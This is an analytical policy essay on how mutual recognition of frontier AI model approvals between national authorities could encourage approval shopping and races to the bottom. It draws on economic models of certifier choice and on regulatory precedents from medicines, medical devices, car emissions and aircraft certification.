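In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions compete by lowering their standards. A might fear that developers will leave for B, and so start approving models that comply with one hacking request in fifty, when its old limit was one in a hundred. It could still take a year over every review.

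Approval shopping requires no change by any authority, because the developer simply chooses among them as they are.

Developers also race one another to build better models. They would do this even if no country reviewed models, and it is the main reason a few months' delay harms them so much.

Developers are in a hurry, so they look for the authority that will approve them fastest, and an authority that loses applicants may speed up its reviews in response. It may do this by dropping some tests, which lowers its standard in practice even though the written rule stays the same. But it can also speed up by hiring more testers, which leaves nobody worse off.

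United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) compares AI developers who shop for lenient jurisdictions to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The article warns that this could lead to a race to the bottom, and one of its remedies is for governments to recognise each other's core safety standards. A common standard would remove much of the reason to look for a lenient country, but developers would still have a reason to look for a fast one, and mutual recognition makes a fast approval more valuable.

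### What a fast approval is worth to a developer

Suppose there are five equal markets, including A and B, and the developer gains $20 million per market for each month earlier it can start selling, or $100 million across all five. A's authority decides six months sooner than B's, and the other three authorities take as long as B's.

- Without recognition, A's speed gets the developer into A's market six months early. That is worth 6 × $20 million, or $120 million.
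- With automatic recognition, A's approval opens all five markets six months early. That is worth 6 × $100 million, or $600 million.

A's staff do the same work in both cases. The extra $480 million comes from four markets whose own authorities have not finished.

The dollar figures are invented, but the ratio between them depends on how large the recognising markets are compared with A's own. If A were only one month faster, recognition would still multiply the value of its speed by five, from $20 million to $100 million. If A had 2% of the total market instead of 20%, its six months would be worth $12 million without recognition and still $600 million with it, which is fifty times as much. So recognition raises the value of a quick decision most in a small country, which may also have few people able to test a frontier model.

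A six-month wait for approval might be a minor loss to a company that expects to sell its product for decades. Frontier models go out of date much faster. If a model has nine months before its successor replaces it, the same wait costs the developer two-thirds of the income it could have earned.

A developer can also lose money from a careless review. Suppose A's quick review makes it five percentage points more likely that a serious flaw reaches customers. The developer will still prefer A if the time saved is worth more than 5% of what such a flaw would cost it. Without recognition, it would choose the slower review if the flaw would cost it more than $2.4 billion, and recognition raises that threshold to $12 billion.

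That comparison holds the potential loss fixed. If the loss also grew fivefold when the model went on sale in five markets, recognition would leave the developer's choice unchanged. Compensation to customers might well grow that much, but damage to the developer's reputation probably would not, because customers everywhere would read about a disaster in one country. And the developer may never have to pay for harm that criminals use its model to inflict on people who aren't its customers.

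### What a fast approval is worth to an authority

The developer receives the $600 million, not the authority in A, but A can still benefit. If application fees fund the authority, each application it wins from B helps to pay its testers. A's government may also hope that the developer will open a laboratory there. A developer that gains $600 million from A's speed can invest far more in A than one that gains $120 million.

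The authority may also want influence. The first authority to review a new kind of model has to design tests for it, and countries that recognise the resulting approval will find it easiest to adopt the same tests. An authority with good tests might reasonably want them to become the common standard before another authority's worse tests do.

These gains matter because A keeps them, while other countries share the harm from a mistake. Suppose that approving a doubtful model would bring each of the five countries $150 million in benefits. It would also carry a 2% chance of an attack costing each country $10 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million per country. On the merits, every country should refuse. But if the approval also brings A $100 million in fees and investment, the sums look different:

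- A alone gains $150 million + $100 million − $200 million, which is $50 million.
- The five countries together gain $750 million + $100 million − $1,000 million, which is a loss of $150 million.

Even this makes the approval look better than it is, because some of the investment would probably have gone to one of the other four countries anyway. Without recognition, country A might still approve the model, but the other four could keep it out of their own firms and public offices.

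Fear of blame may instead make an authority more cautious. An official who approves a model that then causes a disaster can expect a public inquiry, whereas one who takes six months too long will seldom face one. If five countries relied on A's approval, five governments will be angry with A. That could make A slower and more careful than if it were deciding only for itself. But under recognition, officials also have excuses. B's officials can say that they relied on A, and A's officials can say that B could have refused, if the rules allowed it.

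Authorities therefore differ in how likely they are to race. One that is funded by general taxation and has more applications than it can handle gains little by approving first. The risk is greatest where the authority depends on fees, or where the minister who appoints its head is also trying to attract AI companies.

### How many chances an unsafe model gets

Even if no authority rushes its review, recognition can let unsafe models through by giving developers several chances at approval, as in the earlier example with three authorities. If each of *n* independent authorities wrongly approves an unsafe model with probability *a*, they all refuse it with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so at least one approves it with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

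Suppose each of five authorities has a 5% chance (*a*) of approving an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If one approval is enough to enter every market, and the developer keeps applying until it gets one, an unsafe model gets in more than four times as often as with a single review.

The opposite rule is to require approval from all five. An unsafe model then gets through only if all five wrongly approve it, which happens about once in 3.2 million cases. But authorities also refuse some safe models. If each does so 10% of the time, a safe model has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing all five reviews, so the rule blocks 41% of safe models. Requiring three approvals out of five does much better than either extreme, admitting about one unsafe model in 860 and blocking fewer than 1% of safe ones.

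These results depend heavily on the assumption that the authorities judge independently. Suppose instead that a shared test decides the outcome for half of all models, so that all five authorities reach the same answer, right or wrong, and that they judge the other half independently. Each authority's error rates stay at 5% and 10%.

| Rule | Error | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
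| One approval is enough | Unsafe model admitted | 22.6% | 13.8% | 5% |
| | Safe model blocked | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |
| Three of five must approve | Unsafe model admitted | 0.12% | 2.6% | 5% |
| | Safe model blocked | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five must approve | Unsafe model admitted | 0.00003% | 2.5% | 5% |
| | Safe model blocked | 41% | 25.5% | 10% |

Shared tests make the lenient rule safer, because a developer that fails in one country will often fail in the next for the same reason. But they remove most of the protection that the strict rule provides. When half the outcomes are shared, requiring five approvals still lets through one unsafe model in 40.

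Common tests in a recognition scheme make it easier for authority B to understand and accept authority A's results, but they also make it less likely that B would have noticed what A missed. It would help if each authority kept some tests of its own.

In the same calculation, shopping increases *n*, the number of attempts, while racing increases *a*, the chance that each attempt succeeds, so the two risks combine. If competition made all five authorities careless enough to double *a* to 10%, the chance that at least one wrongly approves would rise from 22.6% to 41%.

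### Why careful authorities would still approve too much

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody. In one example, each of twenty countries is able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide this would be a mistake, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

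In the analysis of the unilateralist's curse, no actor is greedy or biased towards acting. Each actor estimates how good the action would be for everyone, and is as likely to guess too low as too high. The action still happens too often, because the most optimistic actor decides for the rest. This resembles an auction in which the winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value.

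A scheme in which one approval opens every market has the same structure. Let *V* be the true value of releasing a model, negative if the release does more harm than good. Each authority estimates *V* with a random error and approves the model if its estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*, an authority wrongly approves a harmful model with probability *a* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). So *a* depends on how harmful the model is, whereas the earlier calculation treated it as fixed for each authority.

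For five authorities whose errors follow a normal distribution, with *V* measured in standard deviations of that error, the formula gives these figures:

| True value of release | One authority wrongly approves | At least one of five wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (clearly harmful) | 2.3% | 11% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
| −0.5 (slightly harmful) | 31% | 84% |

Such a scheme would keep out most clearly harmful models but admit the great majority of slightly harmful ones. Together, many such releases could do a good deal of damage.

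Requiring unanimous approval creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic authority then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

They propose several remedies, most of which have a counterpart in a recognition scheme. The authorities could share their evidence before deciding, which should bring their estimates closer together. If they can't, each could demand a larger margin before acting, to allow for the chance that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the calculation, two actors should each act only if their estimate of the value is above 0.54 standard deviations, and four actors only if it is above 1. By this reasoning, an authority whose approval opens four other markets should be stricter than one that decides only for itself, but the $600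 million premium encourages it to be less strict.

The group could also leave the decision to one member. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards action. Choosing a lead authority by the location of the developer's headquarters works similarly. It gives the developer one attempt at approval instead of five, but offers no protection if that authority is careless. A majority vote does better in the calculation, coming close to what the group would achieve if it knew the true value.

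It is less clear who should vote. Country C has no institute and couldn't review a frontier model, but an attack could still hit its hospitals. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including everyone an action affects and for excluding a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they leave both questions open.

Refusing all recognition would not solve the problem either. If every country follows only its own law, the country that most favours an action is the most likely to allow it. Separate decisions therefore do little to stop published weights from spreading, though they let each country limit lawful use of a hosted model.

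A serious objection to this reasoning is that many people who made lasting contributions did so against the opinion of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses their concession to argue that acting alone has generally been beneficial.

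A lone approval can be right, since each authority in the example refuses 10% of safe models. The objection is stronger for hosted models than for published weights, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model if A turns out to be wrong, and everyone will have learned something in the meantime.

### Why a developer might choose a strict authority

All of this assumes that developers prefer lenient reviewers. But people who need to persuade others sometimes choose strict reviewers, and Lerner and Tirole (2006) explain why in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their theory, the owner of a product or technology chooses a certifier, which studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement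 makes users more willing to adopt it.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) state the theory in symbols in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. With one letter changed from their notation, the benefit to users is *U* = *s* + *b* + *c*, where *s* is the product's known strength, *b* is its hidden quality, which the certifier discovers, and *c* is whatever the owner concedes to users, such as a free licence. The certifier endorses the product if *U* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the owner's profit and *α* measures how much the certifier cares about it. A certifier with a high *α* is friendly to the owner. Users know this, and adopt an endorsed product only if they expect *U* to be at least zero.

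As an example without concessions, let *s* be −2 and let *b* be equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. A certifier that cares only about users endorses the product when *b* is at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. The owner wants a friendlier certifier, so it chooses one that endorses whenever *b* is at least −6, which happens 80% of the time. The average *b* among endorsed products is then 2, so *U* is zero on average and users are just willing to adopt. The owner doesn't choose an even friendlier certifier because users would ignore its endorsement.

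If *s* is −6, users will adopt only if the average *b* among endorsed products is at least 6, so the owner needs a certifier that endorses only when *b* is 2 or more. The theory's main result is that the owner of a weaker product has to choose a stricter certifier, because only a strict one will convince users. This explains how a strict body can win applicants.

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. The friendlier an organisation was to the owners of technology, the fewer concessions it demanded from them, as the theory predicts. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing organisations. The sample included only surviving organisations, so it may have missed some that failed because nobody trusted them. The study also measured licensing rules, which have little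 to do with safety.

It also notes, as background, that traditional standards bodies in that industry are often slow, but that people tend to value their approval more than that of small, invitation-only groups that can agree quickly.

Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, change two of the assumptions, so that the seller already knows whether its product is good and can set the price after the test result comes out. They find that the seller always chooses either the toughest or the softest test available.

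Suppose there are two tests. All good products and half of the bad ones pass the soft test. Half of the good products and no bad ones pass the tough test. Buyers pay a price equal to the probability that the product is good.

- If buyers start out thinking that there is a 20% chance that the product is good, a pass on the soft test raises this to 33%. A pass on the tough test raises it to 100%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. The seller of a good product can expect a price of 0.33 with the soft test and 0.56 with the tough one.
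- If buyers start at 60%, the expected prices are 0.75 with the soft test and 0.71 with the tough one.

The seller chooses the tough test when buyers are sceptical and have little information of their own. Buyers could be in this position when a company few people have heard of releases a new kind of frontier model. A famous developer whose earlier models worked well would be more likely to choose the soft test.

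Some of these assumptions fit frontier AI better than others. A developer can choose where to apply first, as the theories require. But Lerner and Tirole also assume that the certifier discovers the product's quality with certainty, which no tester of frontier models could claim to do.

The largest difference is who suffers if the certifier is wrong. In both theories the users do, so they are careful about whose endorsement they trust. A company buying a frontier model cares whether the model writes good software, but it has much less reason to care whether the model would help a criminal attack somebody else's hospital, and will pay little extra for assurance that it wouldn't. Customers may therefore reward strict testing of reliability or privacy but hardly reward strict testing for misuse.

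If C's government is free to refuse A's approvals, it has the role that users have in the theory, and a developer that wants to enter C's market needs an approval that C respects. Automatic recognition removes that freedom. In the example with *s* at −2, a developer that knew every country had to accept any approval would choose a certifier that endorsed everything, and the average value to users would be −2 instead of zero. The theory thus supports voluntary recognition by well-informed governments, but gives no reason to think automatic recognition is safe.

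Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulating the choice of certifier cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation does harm for attractive ones. Applying these conclusions to frontier models would be a mistake, because much of the potential harm falls on people who have no part in choosing the certifier. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) finds that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. For frontier models, it would also have to give weight to the interests of bystanders.

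### What each recognition rule rewards

The five markets also illustrate what developers gain from faster approval under different rules. Suppose A issues a provisional approval in month 3, which allows sales in A, and its decision becomes final in month 9. B reaches each stage six months later. The table shows how much saving one month at each stage is worth to the developer, if the later stages still take the same time.

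| Rule | One month saved before the provisional approval | One month saved between the provisional approval and the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise nothing | $20 million | Nothing |
| Recognise provisional approvals | $100 million | Nothing |
| Recognise only final decisions | $100 million | $80 million |
| Stop later reviews and accept the first authority's final decision | $100 million | $80 million |

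If countries do not recognise each other's approvals, the developer gains least from hurrying any one authority. It will still press all five, but no authority's approval gives it access to another's market. The developer waits six months longer in four markets than it would if countries recognised provisional approvals. It loses $480 million as a result, and customers in those markets go without any benefit the model would have brought them in that time.

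If countries recognise provisional approvals, the developer gets the entire reward when the authority knows least. It then gains nothing when A completes the review (the zero in the second column), because it has been selling everywhere since month 3. If it fears that the full review will go badly, it gains from every month of delay and may be slow to answer questions. A provisional approval that expires on a fixed date would restore some of the pressure to finish the review.

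Waiting for a final decision postpones the race but does not end it. If the developer applies through A, A's market opens in month 3 and the other four in month 9. If it applies through B, B's market opens in month 9 and the other four in month 15. A's six-month lead is still worth $600 million.

Each month between the provisional approval and the final decision now costs the developer $80 million, so A can attract applicants by making its decisions final sooner. If A cut its appeal period from three months to one, the developer would gain $160 million. A could also limit who is allowed to appeal. Both changes would make it harder for outsiders to expose a bad decision, and giving them that chance is one of the reasons for waiting. A rival could also exploit the rule by bringing a weak appeal and offering to drop it for a payment. The developer would have a reason to pay almost $80 million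 for every month saved.

Finality does discourage careless work if a court is likely to catch it. Suppose that A skips some tests and saves the developer a month, worth $100 million. If that makes a court 20 percentage points more likely to annul the approval, and the developer would then lose six months in all five markets, the expected cost is $120 million, which is more than the developer gains. At 10 percentage points the expected cost is only $60 million, so skipping the tests is still profitable. Since courts tend to look at procedure, an approval might well survive if A followed every step but tested very little.

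If later authorities must stop their reviews, the developer gets one attempt. In the earlier example, an unsafe model would be approved 5% of the time instead of 22.6%. But the developer chooses which authority reviews it by deciding where to file first. If the quickest authority is also the most careless, with an error rate of 10%, that rate applies in every jurisdiction. Authorities would compete to promise fast reviews before the developer files, and the developer could use its first filing to block a stricter review. If the developer can withdraw an application that is going badly and file elsewhere, it again has more than one attempt.

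### When competition between authorities improves them

An authority without competitors has little reason to improve. It can be slow, use outdated tests and charge high fees because developers have nowhere else to go. If developers can choose, a badly run authority loses applicants and has to find out why. A quick approval can also be a sign of quality. An authority may be fast because it has more testers and runs its tests in parallel, and hospitals that need a model to find flaws in their software then get it sooner.

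Hadfield and Clark make the most developed case for competition in AI regulation. Under their scheme of licensed private regulators, a regulator could win customers by finding a cheaper way to reach the safety level that governments require, but not by lowering that level. Each country would decide for itself which regulators to license, so a regulator that many countries distrusted could offer access to only a few markets. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one another for cheating.

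They say the system could fail unless the threat of losing a licence is real, companies can change regulators easily, and there are enough customers. If only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, they will struggle to support several regulators, and each regulator may skimp on its work to keep a client it depends on. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because the law shielded the agencies from liability and no government formally supervised them. Frontier AI has few developers, so having enough customers may be the hardest condition to meet.

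Competition also improves quality only if governments can tell a good authority from a bad one. For rare and serious risks, an authority's record is a poor guide. The British institute tested 16 models in its first year. Suppose an authority reviews about that many each year and four of them are unsafe, so that it sees 20 unsafe models over five years. A careful authority that misses 5% of unsafe models has only a 36% chance of a clean record, while a careless one that misses 10% has a 12% chance. The careless authority will have the better record about 17% of the time, and the two will tie about 21% of the time. This assumes every mistake comes to light and neither authority changes its staff or methods for five years.

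Governments can compare authorities more easily on failures that happen often and that customers notice, such as leaked data or unreliable answers, because they would soon see which authority's approvals were followed by fewer complaints. For attacks that might happen once in a decade, a government would have to read the authority's tests and reasoning, and be free to reject an approval that was based on too little work.

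## What happened in medicines, medical devices, cars and aircraft

In all four industries, approval by one authority has for decades allowed a product to be sold in many markets. If recognition starts a race to approval, authorities in these industries should have competed for applicants by deciding faster or asking for less, and the products they approved should have turned out less safe. There is decent evidence of competition in medicines and some in cars. The evidence on safety is weaker, because researchers have rarely been able to compare similar products with and without recognition, and several of the best-known failures had other causes.

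### Medicines

Since 1995, companies have been able to choose which country leads the EU's common procedure for medicines, and they pay that country's authority a fee.

The sociologists Abraham and Lewis interviewed regulators and company scientists in Britain, Germany and Sweden for *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000). They concluded that agencies dependent on fees had come to see one another as competitors and had cut their review times to attract work, as the theory of a race to approval predicts. But interviews can't show whether the faster reviews were worse, and an agency with more fee income can also speed up reviews by hiring more assessors.

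The EU has since taken many of the most important medicines out of this competition. Companies must submit biotechnology medicines and new treatments for cancer, HIV and diabetes to a central procedure, in which one scientific committee assesses each medicine and one decision applies across the EU. National authorities now compete largely for copies of older medicines, whose effects are better known.

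Authorities also try to review quickly when recognition gives them little reason to. The MHRA, the British regulator, aimed to decide good-quality applications received from January 2024 within 150 days, according to RAPS, when the standard EU review took 210 days and the American target was ten months. A British approval no longer gives access to the EU market, so the MHRA could not have been using that access to attract applicants. It presumably wanted companies to launch in Britain early. The EU has since passed a law to shorten its own reviews (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine approval times in Europe to be cut by almost 15%*). Some of the pressure on review times would therefore exist without recognition.

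Better data exist on how haste affects reviews, but they come from authorities working to their own deadlines, so they are not evidence about recognition. Under a 1992 US law, the FDA could charge companies fees and in return agreed to decide most applications within a fixed time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group, and the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest warning were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

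Later studies also link approval deadlines to safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and found about 1.9 times as many safety events among those approved close to a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that authorities around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Those drugs are associated with more hospital admissions and deaths.

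The danger seems to be a deadline that falls before reviewers have finished, rather than speed alone. Downing and colleagues found less than half as many safety events among drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days than among drugs that took longer, probably because the quickest approvals were also the clearest cases.

It is much harder to tell whether one authority is more careful than another, because few drugs fail badly enough to be withdrawn. *How safe are new drugs* found that companies or regulators eventually withdrew 4.2% of the new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, and cites 2.9% (16 of 548) for the United States. If 3% of one authority's approvals ended in withdrawal and 6% of another's, a study would need roughly 750 drugs from each authority to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Canadian rate also stayed level over the four five-year periods,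 while reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% and prescriptions by only 107%. If doctors had become better at spotting problems, a level withdrawal rate might mean that reviews had become more careful or less careful, depending on what else had changed. The paper raises the possibility that reviews had become less careful, but could not test it without Health Canada's internal documents.

### Medical devices

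The EU leaves the approval of higher-risk devices to notified bodies, which are mostly private. A manufacturer chooses and pays one of these bodies, and can sell throughout the EU once it approves the device. In a BMJ feature, Cohen (2011) wrote that government regulation really starts only when devices are on the market. The United States has a single public authority, the FDA.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received EU approval between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for the kind of device, the approval route, the size of the company and the date, they found a rate of alerts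 and recalls 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

This is probably the most relevant number from the four industries, but it has several weaknesses. The EU-first group of 232 devices includes 103 that had no US approval (TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* wrongly says all 232 lacked it). If most of the alerts concerned those 103, the problem would be that the EU admitted devices the FDA might have kept out, rather than that it approved the same devices too early.

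The US system is also less uniformly strict than the comparison suggests. Of the devices approved in both places, 40% used an American route that only requires manufacturers to show substantial equivalence to an older device. TCTMD reports that the typical gap between the two approvals was one month for these devices and 36.3 months for the 21% that took the strictest route. Even on that route, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials, according to *From Registry to Reality*.

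Recalls may not be a good measure of review quality, either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high risk* describes a later JAMA study by Mooghali and colleagues that found no major consistent association between serious recalls and the clinical evidence available before approval. Perhaps some faults appear only after thousands of patients have the device. In that case, a stricter review would have prevented fewer of the European recalls than the gap between 27% and 14% implies.

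Above all, the EU and the United States differ in many ways besides recognition. A better test would compare notified bodies within the EU to see whether devices certified by the quickest ones fail more often, but secrecy has made that nearly impossible. When British researchers asked manufacturers about 192 devices with safety alerts, including which body had approved each one, only four manufacturers supplied the information (*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*). A notified body that refused to release clinical data described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer", in an email quoted in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices in Europe*, had to use Austrian assessments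 for insurance payments instead of the notified bodies' files. They looked at 27 heart devices that reached the European market three to seven years before the American one, of which only seven had US approval.

Journalists have come closer to observing approval shopping directly. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an artificial hip with the same faults as one already recalled, and approached several notified bodies until they found one prepared to certify it. Their investigation showed that a lenient assessor existed, but not how many real manufacturers looked for one.

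The breast-implant scandal led to the largest reforms, but it is a poorer example of shopping for a lenient certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was a large, well-known German certifier, not an obscure one chosen for its leniency. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and by then several hundred thousand women in dozens of countries had the implants. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty at the time of the fraud to make unannounced visits or test the devices themselves.

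The scandal shows how widely one assessor's failure can spread when other countries recognise its certificates. The United States, which does not recognise European certificates, had never approved PIP's silicone implants. FDA inspectors had criticised the company's factory in 2000.

The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2013 and replaced them with a new regulation that has applied since May 2021. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess each notified body. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Manufacturers need more clinical evidence, and a panel of independent experts examines some of the riskiest implants. But fewer bodies qualified under the new rules, and manufacturers queued for certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028 because it feared that hospitals would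 run short of devices.

Doctors' caution partly made up for Europe's looser approval rules. Hwang told TCTMD that devices approved before a clinical trial sell poorly in Europe until trial results appear. European doctors were in effect waiting for the evidence that the FDA had demanded. This fits the theory that a seller may need a strict certifier to convince its customers, as does the fact that manufacturers obtained US approval for 206 of the 309 devices. But they may simply have wanted to sell in the large American market, so the FDA's reputation should not be credited for all of those approvals.

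Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used the difference between the US and EU systems to estimate how much testing would be best. Longer trials tell doctors more about a device but delay it and make it more expensive to bring to market. In their model, US requirements were indistinguishable from the best possible policy, while the EU would have gained from more testing. In a summary for LSE, they estimate that the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old EU requirement. They studied cardiac stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and warn against carelessly applying the result to other products.

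### Cars

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Such software, called a defeat device, was also banned in the EU. But EU authorities had approved the cars, and an approval from any one of the 28 member states was valid in all of them.

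*Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) sets out the findings of a European Parliament committee that investigated for about a year. The committee questioned officials, engineers and manufacturers at hearings and sent questionnaires to every member state. It could not compel anyone to appear, several governments withheld test data, and the Commission delivered documents late.

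Witnesses said that manufacturers often chose an authority because it was nearby or because they had always used it. Other reasons they gave were speed, fees, language, technical expertise, the minimum number of tests and how flexibly the authority read the rules. The manufacturer usually picked the testing firm as well, and sometimes owned part of it. Extra tests would have cost the firm money and might have led the manufacturer to go elsewhere. The authorities and testing firms denied that this affected their independence, and the Commission said that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest.

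Refusals were rare because manufacturers that expected one withdrew their applications first. This matters for approval shopping because EU law required an authority to tell the others when it rejected a car, but a withdrawn application left no rejection to report. Member states also disagreed on whether a rejected manufacturer could try again elsewhere. Some asked only for a written declaration that no other authority had received or rejected an application.

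The committee therefore established that manufacturers could shop for approvals and had reasons to do so. It did not count how many did, or compare the emissions of cars approved by different authorities.

Competition between authorities probably wasn't the main cause of the diesel emissions scandal, because the careful ones missed the cheating too. All the authorities relied on the same laboratory test, and a single European authority using that test would very likely have approved the same cars. No member state looked for defeat devices before September 2015, although officials had known since 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In later French tests, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their limit outside the laboratory. RDW, the Dutch authority that approved Tesla's system in 2026, found unusual behaviour in 16 of the 30 vehicles it examined.

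The EPA was outside the European system and had already found defeat devices in American cars in 1995 and in trucks in 1998. It required Volkswagen to explain how its emission controls worked, which European authorities did not do for cars. The company's answers led to its confession. Europe learned of the cheating because the United States, a large market, had not recognised the European approvals.

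Recognition did further harm after the cheating became public, because only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval, and that was often the authority of the manufacturer's home country. Germany's authority alleged that some Fiat Chrysler vehicles contained a defeat device. The Italian authority, which had approved them, disagreed, and the Commission mediated the dispute while the cars stayed on sale. By March 2017, no authority in the EU had withdrawn an approval or fined a manufacturer over the affair. The campaign group Transport & Environment put the number of highly polluting diesel cars and vans on European roads at 29 million in *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*.

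Governments also weakened the common standard. The legal limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. When the EU introduced road tests, member states voted to let cars emit 2.1 times the limit at first, or 168 milligrams, and 1.5 times the limit later. Gieseke and Gerbrandy name eleven countries that had strongly opposed the Commission's stricter proposal, including Italy, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Some of these countries took a different position in public.

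In April 2017 Parliament called for the quick adoption of a new approval law, as the European Commission (2017) noted in its reply. The law that followed, Regulation 2018/858, has applied since September 2020. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Each member state has to test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and it can restrict a dangerous or non-compliant car without waiting for the authority that approved it. Member states still recognise each other's approvals, but the approving authority is no longer the only one that can correct its mistakes. There seems to be no study yet of whether these changes have made cars cleaner or safer.

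Courts settled part of the original dispute much later. Many manufacturers had programmed pollution controls to weaken outside a narrow temperature range, and claimed this protected the engine. In July 2022, the European Court of Justice ruled against a Volkswagen system that worked fully only between 15 and 33°C, because much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year.

### Aircraft

In aviation, the country where an aircraft is designed does the main certification. Other countries then validate the certificate, concentrating on new features and on where their rules differ from those of the certifying country. This system makes it hard for a manufacturer to choose a favourable authority, but it also makes everyone else depend on the certifying country's authority.

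Recognition usually works very well in aviation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and reports that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. Many things besides certification contribute to that record, but it suggests that recognition does not inevitably make a product dangerous.

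The Boeing 737 MAX is the main exception. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017, and other authorities then certified it too. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by itself, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

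The FAA invited experts from nine foreign authorities and NASA to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The 28 members and their independent chairman met for four weeks in total and spent two of them going through Boeing's records. They did not review the whole aircraft or decide whether it should fly again, and their recommendations did not need unanimous support.

They found that the FAA had followed its rule for certifying changes to an existing design. Under that rule, parts that a change does not affect need no new assessment, so the MAX had to meet some requirements that dated from the original 737 of 1967. The rule worked for separate changes but did not deal properly with their combined effect or with how pilots would react to several alarms at once. Boeing had designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then adapted it for slow flight and made it much more aggressive.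 The chairman asked in a letter whether poor communication had kept people from seeing the consequences.

Too few FAA specialists worked on the 737 Max project, and Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees whom the FAA had authorized to approve design changes (Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall* (2019)). AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the reviewers as saying that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA supervises it properly.

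Boeing was competing with another manufacturer, Airbus, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* has a section on that pressure. Authorities were not racing each other, so the case is better evidence about relying on a lead authority, whose mistakes affect every country that trusts it.

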